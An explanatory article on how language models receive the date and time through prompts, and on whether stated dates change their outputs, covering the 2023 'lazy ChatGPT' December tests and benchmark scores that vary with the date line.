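# Do language models respond to the date and time stated in a prompt?

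## How a language model is told the date and time

A language model is a computer program that calculates which text is likely to follow the text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People ask them how many days remain until a deadline, who currently holds a public office, or whether it is too late to phone a customer, and the right answer depends on the date or time. Some replies also change with the date when it should be irrelevant. Researchers found that test scores changed when they altered only the day in the prompt.

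A language model has no clock. When a chatbot gives today's date correctly, the date usually came from text that a person or software added to the model's input.

### Why a model cannot observe the time

A language model receives text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The list for gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. A date such as 2025-06-28 becomes a short sequence of numbers, and the next day's date becomes almost the same sequence.

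The model combines these numbers with its weights, the billions of values set by training, to calculate how likely each token in the list is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, until the reply is complete. Ordinary use does not change the weights. The calculation uses only the weights and the tokens, and neither contains the real time, meaning the moment at which the model runs. The computer has a clock, but the calculation does not read it.

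In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on prompts that contained a date. When the date in the prompt stayed the same, the outputs were identical, even though the actual time had changed between runs. They had to fix the random seed, because models normally choose each token partly at random. Hardware and the number of requests that a server processes together can also change a reply, but none of these factors gives the model the current time.

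A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. For gpt-oss, it is June 2024. The weights are the same whether someone runs the model one month or three years after the cutoff, so they don't indicate how much time has passed since. Developers sometimes give two dates, one for the end of the training data and one up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, both dates are June 2026, as the software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

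A model can be wrong about events that happened before its cutoff. Anthropic had to state in its instructions for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because of its cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, one of the 4.6 models, more than six months after the inauguration. Models seem to learn so little about the last months before their cutoff that older text can outweigh it. Anthropic dropped the sentence about Trump for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026.

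### How the date and the hour get into the prompt

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it replies. A stated time is any date, hour or timestamp in the prompt, whether true or false. A date string is the exact characters that express a stated time. Stated times can enter the prompt in several ways.

The system prompt is the most familiar way to tell a model the date. It contains instructions that come before the user's first message, and the company that runs a chatbot usually writes it. Anthropic, which publishes some of its system prompts, explained in May 2026 that its web and mobile apps use them to supply up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. The wording varies between models. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *system prompts* include the words "The current date is", followed by a placeholder that software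 replaces with the actual date.

Newer prompts also explain how to use the date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of November 9, 2026, puts the date placeholder in a passage about the knowledge cutoff. The passage instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. Giving the model two dates and the relation between them pushes it much more strongly to work out what the current date implies than a date line alone. The same prompt describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1. Because those events fall after the cutoff, the prompt says that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Claude likewise learns the current date only from the prompt.

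The placeholder appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end, which Willison points out makes sense for caching. A provider can store the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it as long as that opening stays the same. Changing the date invalidates the stored computation from that point on, so putting the date near the end preserves most of it.

These published prompts show only part of current practice. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends text to the model. A programmer who uses Claude through the API cannot count on the date line that users of the app get.

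A chat template can also supply the date. A model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, and the chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that software puts around the messages. The special tokens mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's reply begin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that the default templates of gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 3.1 insert the current date above any system prompt the user has written. In the gpt-oss format, the opening message names the model, then gives the knowledge cutoff and the current date on separate lines, followed by settings for how long the model should reason. OpenAI's example gives 2024-06 as the cutoff and 2025-06-28 as the current date. OpenAI's software uses the date on which the conversation started, so a chat that runs past midnight would keep the previous day's date unless other software updates the line.

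Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a much shorter prompt for their multiple-choice tests. With a date and a question filled in for illustration, the whole of it reads:

```
Current date: 26 June 2024.
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A special token marks the start of each part of the prompt. The system prompt starts at the first line, the user's turn at "Question", and the model's turn at "Answer:". The model then calculates a probability for each of the four letters. The calculation uses every token in the prompt, including those in the date line, even though the date is irrelevant to the question about planets.

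A provider can also add the date on its own servers after the user sends the request. This and the insertion of a date by a chat template are both date injection, the automatic addition of the current date to a prompt, often unseen by the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that gave the current date although their text contained none. They also found it with Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Qwen3's default template has no date line, and they left the system prompt empty and allowed no tools or internet access. The model still answered that it was July 10, 2026, and added that the date came from the context provided. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence. However, a model whose developers had described it in 2025 could hardly have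 guessed the right day in July 2026 by chance, so the correct date is strong evidence of injection. The same model can therefore receive a date from one host and none from another.

Individual messages can carry timestamps as well. Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi (2024), in *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts*, took nine years of instant messages between two of them and wrote the date and time in front of each message, down to a tenth of a second. They then trained existing language models further on this record. The models learned to predict when the next message would come (*t*), then who would send it (*s*), then what it would say (*m*), each step depending on the conversation so far (*h*) and on the steps before it:

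p(t, s, m | h) = p(t | h) × p(s | h, t) × p(m | h, t, s)

In the last factor, the words of a message depend on the timestamp written before them, so the timestamp can affect what the message says. These models wrote a time for their next message but did not measure time. An ordinary program checked the real clock and held each message until the time the model had written. If the user wrote something sooner, the program normally discarded the waiting message and had the model produce a new one.

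A clock tool is a program that returns the current time on request. In the gpt-oss format, the model writes a request and ends it with a special token. The surrounding software then stops the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt as a new message, and the model continues from the longer prompt. OpenAI's example is a weather service, but a clock would work the same way. The time is correct when it arrives but becomes increasingly out of date. The model may also reply that it has no access to the time instead of requesting it. Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a general instruction against this kind of mistake, which is to search for a suitable tool before denying a capability.

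Users can write the time themselves, as in "it's nearly midnight here". They may also paste text that lets a model infer it, such as a log file whose last entry is from this morning.

The model receives the date and time as text by all of these routes. It can compare a stated time with other text in the prompt or with what it learned in training, which sometimes exposes a false date, but it cannot check the stated time against the real time. This is awkward for users but convenient for researchers, who can test a model on any date by stating it in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their models with dates spanning the whole of 2024.

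### Three explanations for a changed reply

Suppose a user pastes in some code and writes "It is 2:47 AM. Fix this bug." and the reply differs from the one that "Fix this bug." gets on its own. The model may have taken the late hour into account, but the difference could also have two less interesting causes.

A token effect is a change in output caused by any change of characters in the prompt, whatever they mean. The extra sentence adds several tokens, and every later step of the calculation uses them. When two next words are almost equally likely, a small change in the calculation determines which one is chosen, and a different word early in a reply changes later words too. The reply might name a variable differently, repair a different line, or get the repair wrong. If this is the explanation, the change is unrelated to its being night. "It is 2:47 PM" could alter the reply just as much,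 and so could a placebo string, which is text of similar form that has no bearing on time, such as "It is file 247 B."

A learned association is a change in output that reflects what the training text links with a given time. People writing about being at a computer at 2:47 AM often mention tiredness, coffee, emergencies and needing to go to bed, so training makes such words more likely after a time like that. The reply might open with sympathy about the late night or close with advice to get some sleep, while the repair itself stays the same. The association can persist even when the user's situation makes it inappropriate. For example, a user who adds that she works nights and started her shift at two might still be told to go to bed.

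Temporal inference is a change in output that results from working out what the stated time implies for the task. At 2:47 AM, the colleagues who could review a change are probably asleep, so the reply might propose a small repair that is easy to undo and leave the larger rewrite for the morning. If the pasted code starts a backup at 3:00, thirteen minutes remain, so the reply might begin with how to stop the backup. The night worker would get no advice about sleep. Rewording the time should also matter little, because "thirteen minutes to three in the morning" has the same implications as "2:47 AM", even though the tokens differ.

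Association and inference overlap. A model must have learned from text that people sleep at night before it can infer anything from the hour, and both explanations predict that it will tell a tired programmer to get some sleep. They differ in whether other facts in the prompt can change the reply. A model that is making an inference should respond to the night shift or the backup at 3:00, whereas one relying on a bare association will tend to override or miss them. More than one explanation can also hold for the same reply, with sympathy that comes from association and a repair that comes from inference. A single reply is therefore weak evidence, and tests that separate the explanations have to compare many replies to prompts that differ in controlled ways.

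### What "awareness of time" can mean

For a language model, awareness of time can only mean using a stated or inferred time consistently across tasks. If the system prompt gives the date as June 26, 2026, a model that uses it consistently will treat a deadline of June 20 as past, give the age of someone born in September 1990 as 35, and write about 2025 in the past tense. If its knowledge cutoff is a year earlier, it will also warn that its list of government ministers may be out of date. Awareness in this sense comes in degrees, since a model may get the age right but still call the deadline upcoming. Researchers can measure it from outputs alone, and the definition leaves open whether a model experiences anything.

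A model can also be fully aware of the time in this sense without perceiving a clock. If the software writes the wrong date into the system prompt, and nothing else in the prompt or the training text contradicts it, the model will be wrong about the deadline, the age and the ministers, because it will base all three on that date.

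## Shorter answers in December: the GPT-4 Turbo test of 2023

In November and December 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that it had become "lazy", giving shorter answers than before or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. Science Times (2023) describes a user who asked for help with some data on the day after Thanksgiving and was told to fill in the rest. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, did some informal testing and thought the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he thought ChatGPT could still do these tasks but now tended to hand them back to the user.

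OpenAI replied on X on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the change was not intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In a longer statement quoted by CIO Dive, the company said that training chat models is "not a clean industrial process" and that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behavior. It also warned that a change may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to detect.

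Users proposed the winter-break hypothesis. Mike Swoopskee suggested that the model might have learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. This association could have affected its answers because ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the date, as Willison pointed out at the time, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. If the weights had stayed the same since November 11, the date was one of the few things in the input that still changed from day to day.

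However, the hypothesis requires that the text people write in December be less detailed, not just that people slow down. A programmer who postpones a project until January leaves no short December code for a model to learn from. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that December text could be less detailed, but he found the idea a little surprising.

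A change of model was a simpler explanation. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, around the time the complaints began, and SlashGear considered a switch to it the most reasonable cause, although OpenAI had not said that ChatGPT was moving to the new model. Models had also changed before for reasons unrelated to winter. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* cites research from Stanford and Berkeley, published in July 2023, which found that the capabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over three months.

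### Rob Lynch's test

Either the date or a new model could have caused the complaints. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the effect of the date by using the same model and changing the month in the prompt. He posted the result on X on December 11, and Willison (2023) quotes it.

Lynch used GPT-4 Turbo through the API, which let him write the system prompt. He wrote two versions, one saying that it was May and the other that it was December. With each, he gave the model the same coding prompt, which asked it to implement a machine learning task without libraries of ready-made code. He collected 477 completions for each version and compared their lengths.

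The May completions averaged 4,298 characters and the December completions 4,086. Lynch compared the means with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages against the random variation in the data, and reported a p-value below 2.28e-07. If the two prompts produced the same average length, a difference at least this large would turn up less than once in four million such tests.

The post gives no figure for how much individual completions varied, but the other numbers imply one. A p-value of 2.28e-07 with samples of this size corresponds to a difference of about 5.2 standard errors, so:

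```
difference          = 4,298 − 4,086    = 212 characters (4.9% of the May mean)
standard error      = 212 / 5.2        ≈ 41 characters
standard deviation  = 41 / √(2 / 477)  ≈ 630 characters
effect size         = 212 / 630        ≈ 0.34
```

The standard error is the uncertainty in the difference between the means, and the standard deviation is the typical spread of individual completions. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation. This calculation treats the reported p-value as exact. If the true p-value was smaller, the effect size was somewhat larger.

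The 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to 290 characters, or 3% to 7% of the length of a May completion. An effect size of 0.34 is modest. If the distribution of lengths is roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen December completion would be shorter than a randomly chosen May one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference.

A gap of 212 characters is a few lines of code in a program that fills more than a page. According to SlashGear, Ian Arawjo, a researcher who tried to repeat the test, argued that users would not notice such a small difference. That seems right, and it means the difference could not explain the complaints even if it was real. Lynch also measured length, whereas users had complained about unfinished work. Length is a poor measure of that, because a short program can be complete and a long reply can be mostly advice on how to write the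 program yourself.

The 477 completions per month measure the difference between two particular prompts very precisely, but they don't show whether another coding task would produce the same difference. Because the test used only one date string per month, it also can't separate the effect of the month from the effect of the characters used to write it. The result is therefore as compatible with a token effect as with the winter-break hypothesis.

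### Arawjo's reply

Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, posted his own result on December 12, which Science Times quotes as "Still can't reproduce at N=240". He suggested that the results might disagree because the response lengths failed the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data fit a normal distribution, or bell curve. He concluded that a t-test was the wrong way to compare the means, and that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder".

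Arawjo almost certainly drew his own samples rather than re-analyzing Lynch's data. He wrote of failing to reproduce the result, and his count of 240 matches neither Lynch's 477 completions per month nor the total of 954. His null result therefore doesn't change what Lynch's data show, and his objection to the t-test has to be judged separately. Press accounts combined the two claims. In *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, van der Watt (2023) wrote that Arawjo called Lynch's test invalid, ran the right kind of test and found no difference, which a reader could easily take to mean that the difference in Lynch's own data had disappeared on re-analysis.

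The objection is weak for samples this large. A t-test compares means, and if the experiment were repeated many times, the means of large samples would follow a nearly normal distribution even if the individual values did not (the central limit theorem). Averaging 477 independent values divides their skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, by the square root of 477, or about 22, so even if the lengths were very lopsided, the distribution of their mean would be almost symmetrical.

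Extreme outliers could still distort the comparison, but a completion's length must fall between zero and the model's output limit, and a standard deviation of 630 around a mean of more than 4,000 leaves little room for them. Failing the Shapiro-Wilk test is also unremarkable, because with hundreds of observations the test detects departures from normality that are too small to affect a comparison of means. Non-normal data might make Lynch's exact p-value somewhat wrong, since p-values that small depend on the far tails of the distribution, but the non-normality is very unlikely to have turned an ordinary chance difference into one of 5.2 standard errors.

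Arawjo's failure to find the difference in new completions is better evidence against Lynch's result. How much better depends on power, the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For an effect size of 0.34 and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the power of a t-test is:

| Completions per month | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| 80 | 56% |
| 120 | 74% |
| 240 | 96% |

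Arawjo doesn't say in his post whether N=240 means 240 completions for each month or 240 in total. If he had 240 for each month, he had only about a 4% chance of missing an effect as large as Lynch's. A null result would then be strong evidence against an effect that large, because it would be more than 20 times as likely without the effect as with it. If he had 120 for each month, the chance of missing it was 26%, and a null result would be less than four times as likely without the effect as with it. A rank-based test, the usual choice for non-normal data, would have had similar power in either case.

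These figures also assume that Lynch's estimate was about right. If the true effect size were 0.21, the low end of the estimate's confidence interval, even a test with 240 completions per month would detect it only 63% of the time. Arawjo's sample could not support his conclusion that there was no seasonal effect at all.

Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondhand account, describes another attempt, in which a user collected 80 completions for each month with ChainForge, a program for comparing prompts. The t-test gave a p-value of about 0.089, short of significance, but this shouldn't be counted as a second failure to replicate. It may have been Arawjo's own first try, since his "still" implies an earlier one. With 80 completions per month, the test had little better than an even chance of detecting Lynch's effect. The p-value also implies an effect size of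 about 0.27, which would be close to Lynch's 0.34 if the December answers were again shorter, but the account doesn't give the direction.

Larger samples could have settled the matter and would not have been very expensive. Ximalaya Technology Team put the cost of Lynch's test at about $28 per run, and about 185 completions for each month would have given a 90% chance of detecting the effect he reported.

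Lynch and Arawjo could both have reported their results correctly. If the difference came from the exact characters of Lynch's prompts, a small change in wording or settings might have removed it. A general tendency to write less in December should have been less sensitive to such changes. Zaharia thought the difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". Lynch's p-value makes it very unlikely that chance in sampling the completions explains the difference, but the t-test doesn't account for chance in the choice of the two date strings.

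### Refusals and discounts on every day of the year

Testing every date string reduces the dependence on any two. *Profanity Patterns* (Schultz, 2024) did this in July 2024 with gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Schultz published the test on the blog of SplxAI, which sells security testing for chatbots and so has a commercial interest in showing that they behave unpredictably. The post includes graphs but no statistical tests.

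Schultz imitated ChatGPT's system prompt, including its date line, and asked the model to type a swear word eight times. He chose this request because the model complied about half the time on one of his starting dates, so the rate could rise or fall. He sent it 100 times for every day of 2023, 2024 and 2025, a total of nearly 110,000 requests. He counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

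The most informative result comes from his preliminary run, in which the share of requests that the model granted ranged from about 30% to 90% across seven consecutive dates in July 2024. Each share is based on 100 answers, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Random sampling cannot plausibly explain a gap of 60 points, and neither can the season, because all seven dates fall in the same week. Unless the model had inferred the days of the week and its answers depended on them, the natural explanation is a token effect.

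If two neighboring days can differ this much, a difference found by any test that compares one date in May with one in December may have nothing to do with the months. Refusals of a borderline request are probably more sensitive than the length of a program, though, so the swings in Lynch's test may not be the same size.

The results for the full three years were so erratic that Schultz smoothed them by averaging each day with the 14 days before it. He then saw a monthly cycle, with low points around late February and in October and November. He didn't single out December. A model that reacted to the number of the day would be expected to show a monthly cycle, since the numbers 01 to 28 recur every month. Some of the slower waves may come from the smoothing, because a moving average can make irregular data look cyclical.

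Schultz next tested whether the model was responding to the meaning of the date or to its tokens. He wrote the same dates in digits, as in "2024-07-21", and in words, as in "July twenty-first, two thousand twenty-four". If the model had responded to the meaning, the two curves should have looked alike, but they were very different. The comparison is imperfect because he had also changed the rest of the system prompt to one that told the model never to decline a request. With dates in digits, the model now complied almost every time, which left little variation to compare. Schultz thought he could see dips around March and October in both curves "if you squint your eyes a little".

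In another task, Schultz told the model to act as a salesman, asked it for a football, and recorded the discount it offered for each date in 2024. Discounts were highest in the middle of the month, and this time the curves for digits and words moved together. The two spellings share few tokens, so the tokens alone are a poor explanation for the agreement. An association with the number itself might explain it, because "15" and "fifteenth" mean the same and the model had to answer with a number, but that would have nothing to do with the time of year. Schultz doesn't report how many answers he collected per day for this task, so it's hard to judge how firm the pattern is, and he thought it insufficient to show a deep connection between dates and discounts.

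For one date, 2024-05-28, the model gave no usable discount and instead returned a string of commas and the word "may" over and over. Schultz suspected that the model had turned the 05 into "May" and then tried to fit the word into a sentence.

### Twenty puzzles at every hour

Kelvin Law tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, varying the hour instead of the date. He used 20 short problems in arithmetic, letter counting and logic, each with a single correct answer. He asked each problem 20 times with no time in the prompt and 20 times for each of the 24 hours, using a sentence such as "It is currently 2:00 AM". In total he made 10,000 requests, 400 for each hour and 400 with no time.

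GPT-5.1 scored 85.2% when the prompt did not mention the time and between 73% and 77% when it did, whatever the hour. If the model had learned to imitate tired people, it should have done worse at 3 AM than at 10 AM, but it did not.

Law traced most of the loss to the format of the answers. Asked how many times the letter "e" appears in "nevertheless", the model replied with only the number when the prompt didn't mention the time. When the prompt did, the model wrote a full sentence containing the same correct number, which the scoring program marked wrong because it expected only a number. According to Law, a remark about the time resembles the opening of a conversation, so the model answers conversationally. The model would then have learned to associate mentions of the time with small talk, whatever the hour.

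The 400 answers behind each score are also little more evidence than 20 would be, because they come from 20 problems repeated 20 times each at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly software picks each token, and at zero the model gives nearly the same reply every time. A single problem that goes from always right to always wrong lowers the score by 5 percentage points, so the whole drop of 8 to 12 points could come from about two problems. Law also didn't include a placebo string, such as "It is currently raining". That sentence might have made the replies just as chatty, in which case the test would show an effect of extra sentences in general rather than of time.

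### Answer length in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Lynch's test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with dates throughout a year, but they scored multiple-choice answers, so length did not affect the scores.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) came closest to a modern check in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They tested six downloadable models, released in 2024 and 2025, on questions whose answers don't depend on the date, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always selected the most likely next token. With that setting and a fixed configuration, the same date gave exactly the same answer every time, so any difference between the answers for two dates came from the date string.

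Changing the date changed answer length by an average of 5% for Mistral's model, 11% or 12% for two Llama models and IBM's Granite, 17% for gpt-oss, and 27% for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Each average covers 384 questions, all asked under each of the nine dates.

These percentages measure how much the length of each answer changed, whether it grew or shrank, so they can't be compared directly with Lynch's 5%. Lynch compared averages, in which increases and decreases mostly cancel out. A model whose answers vary in length by 27% from date to date might still write just as much, on average, in December as in May. The figures do show that an irrelevant date can easily change the length of an individual answer, even if the model has no seasonal habit.

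Zahran and colleagues also measured how much each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted a model's next-token probabilities from those under a baseline date. The month mattered most for the Llama models. In the smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B, January dates shifted the output five times as much as the median date did, and dates in mid-December 2024 were also among those with the largest effects. For Mistral's model and gpt-oss, the year mattered more than the month.

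A winter date can have an unusual effect on a particular model, although a shift in probabilities doesn't show whether its answers get shorter. The differences between models are evidence against the winter-break hypothesis as a general explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so if models learned from it to do less work in December, that month should have an unusual effect on most of them.

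## Benchmark scores that change with the date

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers compare language models by the share each gets right, often to a tenth of a percentage point. People therefore expect an unchanged model's score to stay the same from one day to the next.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested that expectation by changing only the date line in the system prompt. They ran each model on each test 365 times, with dates from January 1 to December 31, 2024. The nine models were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Outputs were identical when the date stayed the same, so any difference came from the date line.

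The researchers used six datasets. Three are multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school and university subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge has school-level science questions. The other three need longer outputs. GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, HumanEval has short Python functions to write, which are checked by running tests, and WMT has English sentences to translate. The researchers used gpt-oss 120B to look for questions whose answers depend on the date, and it found none.

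The table gives the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst dates.

| Benchmark | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap | Model with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 | 3.51 | gpt-oss 120B |
| GPQA | 3.80 | 6.06 | gpt-oss 120B |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 | 2.53 | gpt-oss 120B |
| GSM8K | 7.75 | 14.42 | gpt-oss 120B |
| HumanEval | 4.81 | 7.32 | Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B |

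The average across the three multiple-choice tests was 2.52 points. Translation was scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. The largest gap was 2.84 BLEU points, for gpt-oss 120B translating into Czech. Developers often report improvements of less than one BLEU point.

The date also changed the models' ranking on MMLU. Qwen3-Next came first and Llama 3.1 70B fifth with June 26 in the prompt, but gpt-oss 120B came first and Llama 3.1 70B third with June 27.

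### No date suits every model

If language models had learned to do worse at certain times of year, the same dates should lower scores for many models, and on several tests for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for these patterns in the multiple-choice results and found almost none.

Across the 27 combinations of model and test, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose steadily through the year, and 0 would mean no trend. Scores from the same date were also compared in pairs, either one model's scores on two tests or two models' scores on the same test. The two scores were both above or both below their yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

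This is the most informative result in the study because it favors a token effect over a learned association with the season. Each model has its own weights and each test has its own borderline questions, so changing the characters in the date should affect answers differently across models and tests. A seasonal association should not reverse from one test to the next. Even models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and a chat template, did not agree on which dates gave higher scores.

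The analysis could still have missed a small seasonal effect. If every model scored one point lower on MMLU throughout December, and scores otherwise varied from date to date about as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B, two models would agree on about 54% of dates, not far above the observed 51%. The dip would be clearer in the correlation between their scores, which would be about 0.2, whereas the actual correlations between models centered on zero. A half-point dip would be easy to miss, since it would give about 52% agreement and a correlation below 0.1. The analysis also covers only correct answers to multiple-choice questions, so it can't rule out that some models write less in December.

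Some models' scores did drift over the year on some tests. The 27 correlations ranged from -0.40 to 0.53. If the 365 dates were independent, a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction would rarely occur by chance. But neighboring dates aren't independent, because they share the name of the month. If the word "June" makes a model more likely to answer a borderline question correctly, it may do so for thirty days in a row, even if the model doesn't associate June with anything relevant to the question. That would fit the finding by Zahran and colleagues that the month mattered most for the Llama models.

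Other changes to the system prompt had similar effects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with six versions of the instructions, from an empty prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" and longer descriptions of an expert. The standard deviation of accuracy divided by its mean was 0.78%, both across the six wordings and across the dates. In a preliminary experiment, changing the user's location in the prompt changed accuracy by a comparable amount. A location has no bearing on time, so it serves as a rough control for the date.

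On all three multiple-choice tests, removing the date left each model's accuracy within the range of its scores with different dates.

The results from Zahran and colleagues allow another check. They counted how many questions changed between right and wrong when the date changed, using 96 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions changed, but the score moved by a median of only 2.3 points because gains and losses mostly canceled out. If a date made a model generally better or worse, most changes would go in the same direction. If it only disturbed borderline answers, the changes should behave like coin tosses. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, where 20.5% of the questions changed, coin tosses would predict:

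```
questions that changed  = 20.5% of 96    ≈ 19.7
typical net change      = 0.8 × √19.7    ≈ 3.55 questions
change in score         = 3.55 / 96      ≈ 3.7 points
```

The actual score changed by 3.5 points on average. The same calculation for the median of 6.6% predicts about 2.1 points, close to the observed 2.3. The dates seem to have changed which questions these models got right without changing their overall ability. Zahran and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy against their baseline date for any date they scored from those three years, although 96 questions are too few to rule out a small loss.

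### Which answers change

On the multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence was 84% on MMLU questions where its answer stayed the same all year and 42% on questions where it changed. When the top letter has only 42%, another letter can be almost as probable, and a slight change in the calculation can make that letter the answer.

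All nine models were less confident on the questions whose answers changed, but some were still very confident. Gemma 3 4B averaged 89% confidence on these questions, compared with more than 99% on the stable ones. Low confidence can therefore help identify fragile answers, but only when compared with the same model's other answers, not with a fixed threshold.

This also helps explain why the gaps were smallest on ARC-Challenge. Most of the models answered about 90% of those questions correctly, so few answers were close calls. gpt-oss 120B had the largest multiple-choice gap, on GPQA, where it got only 32% right without a date, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in this test it had to choose a letter immediately.

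Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU varied more from date to date with chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to reason step by step before answering. One might expect the opposite, since an irrelevant date should matter less if the model works through the question.

Their explanation is that a longer reply has more places where the date can change a word and so lead to a different solution. This would also explain the large gaps on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution before the answer that is scored. Putting five solved examples in the prompt made little difference on the multiple-choice tests, where the average gap fell from 2.52 points to 2.27.

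This comparison does not fully separate the effect of the date from the effect of random sampling. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read the probabilities directly, so no randomness was involved. For chain-of-thought, GSM8K, HumanEval and translation, they sampled tokens at random, using each model's default settings and a fixed random seed. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable because the software uses the same sequence of random numbers each time. But once a different date changes one word of the reply, the remaining random numbers apply to a different text, and the rest of the reply is much like a fresh random sample.

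The GSM8K gaps may include a lot of variation that would also appear if only the seed changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems and always gets the same result on the other 112. Across 365 runs, its best and worst scores would typically differ by nearly 10 points even if the date had no effect. The researchers don't report a comparison across seeds, which would show how much the date adds.

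Zahran and colleagues avoided this problem by always selecting the most likely token. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, 38% to 81% of final answers still differed in at least one character, depending on the model, but only 2.7% to 15.9% changed between right and wrong. Their study, rather than the 14-point gap on GSM8K, is the best evidence that a date can change long replies without random sampling.

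### How to read a gap between the best and worst dates

The difference between the best and worst of 365 dates is much larger than the difference a researcher would normally see between two days. Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU shows how much larger. Its accuracy was about 67%, and the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of that:

```
standard deviation across dates       = 0.78% × 67    ≈ 0.52 points
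average gap between two random dates  = 1.13 × 0.52   ≈ 0.6 points
gap between the best and worst dates                  = 2.1 points
```

The factor of 1.13 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between two random draws from a bell curve. Someone who tests this model on two random days should therefore expect a difference of about 0.6 points, less than a third of the published gap. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of dates tested. If scores follow a bell curve, it averages 2.7 standard deviations for seven dates and nearly 6 for 365.

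The number of questions matters even more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 1,319 questions for GSM8K, but it appears from the gaps that they used about a tenth of them. With 132 questions, each is worth 0.76 points, and eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are whole multiples of that. For example, 9.85 points is 13 questions and 12.88 points is 17. If they had used all 1,319 questions, those eight gaps would all have to be very close to multiples of ten questions by coincidence.

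MMLU shows a similar pattern. The researchers list 14,042 questions, but 16 of the 18 gaps, with and without solved examples, are multiples of 1/285, which would correspond to five questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Using a subset would have been sensible, since running nine models on the full test for 365 dates would take about 46 million answers. The evidence is indirect, though, and the accuracies without a date don't fit 285 questions any better than chance, so those runs may have used a different number. The HumanEval and GPQA results fit the benchmarks' full sizes of 164 and 198 questions, though the GPQA fit is somewhat weaker.

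Converted into questions, the gaps look more alike:

| Benchmark | Likely number of questions | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 | 6.6 questions | 10 questions |
| GPQA | 198 | 7.5 questions | 12 questions |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.9 questions | 12 questions |
| GSM8K | 132 | 10.2 questions | 19 questions |

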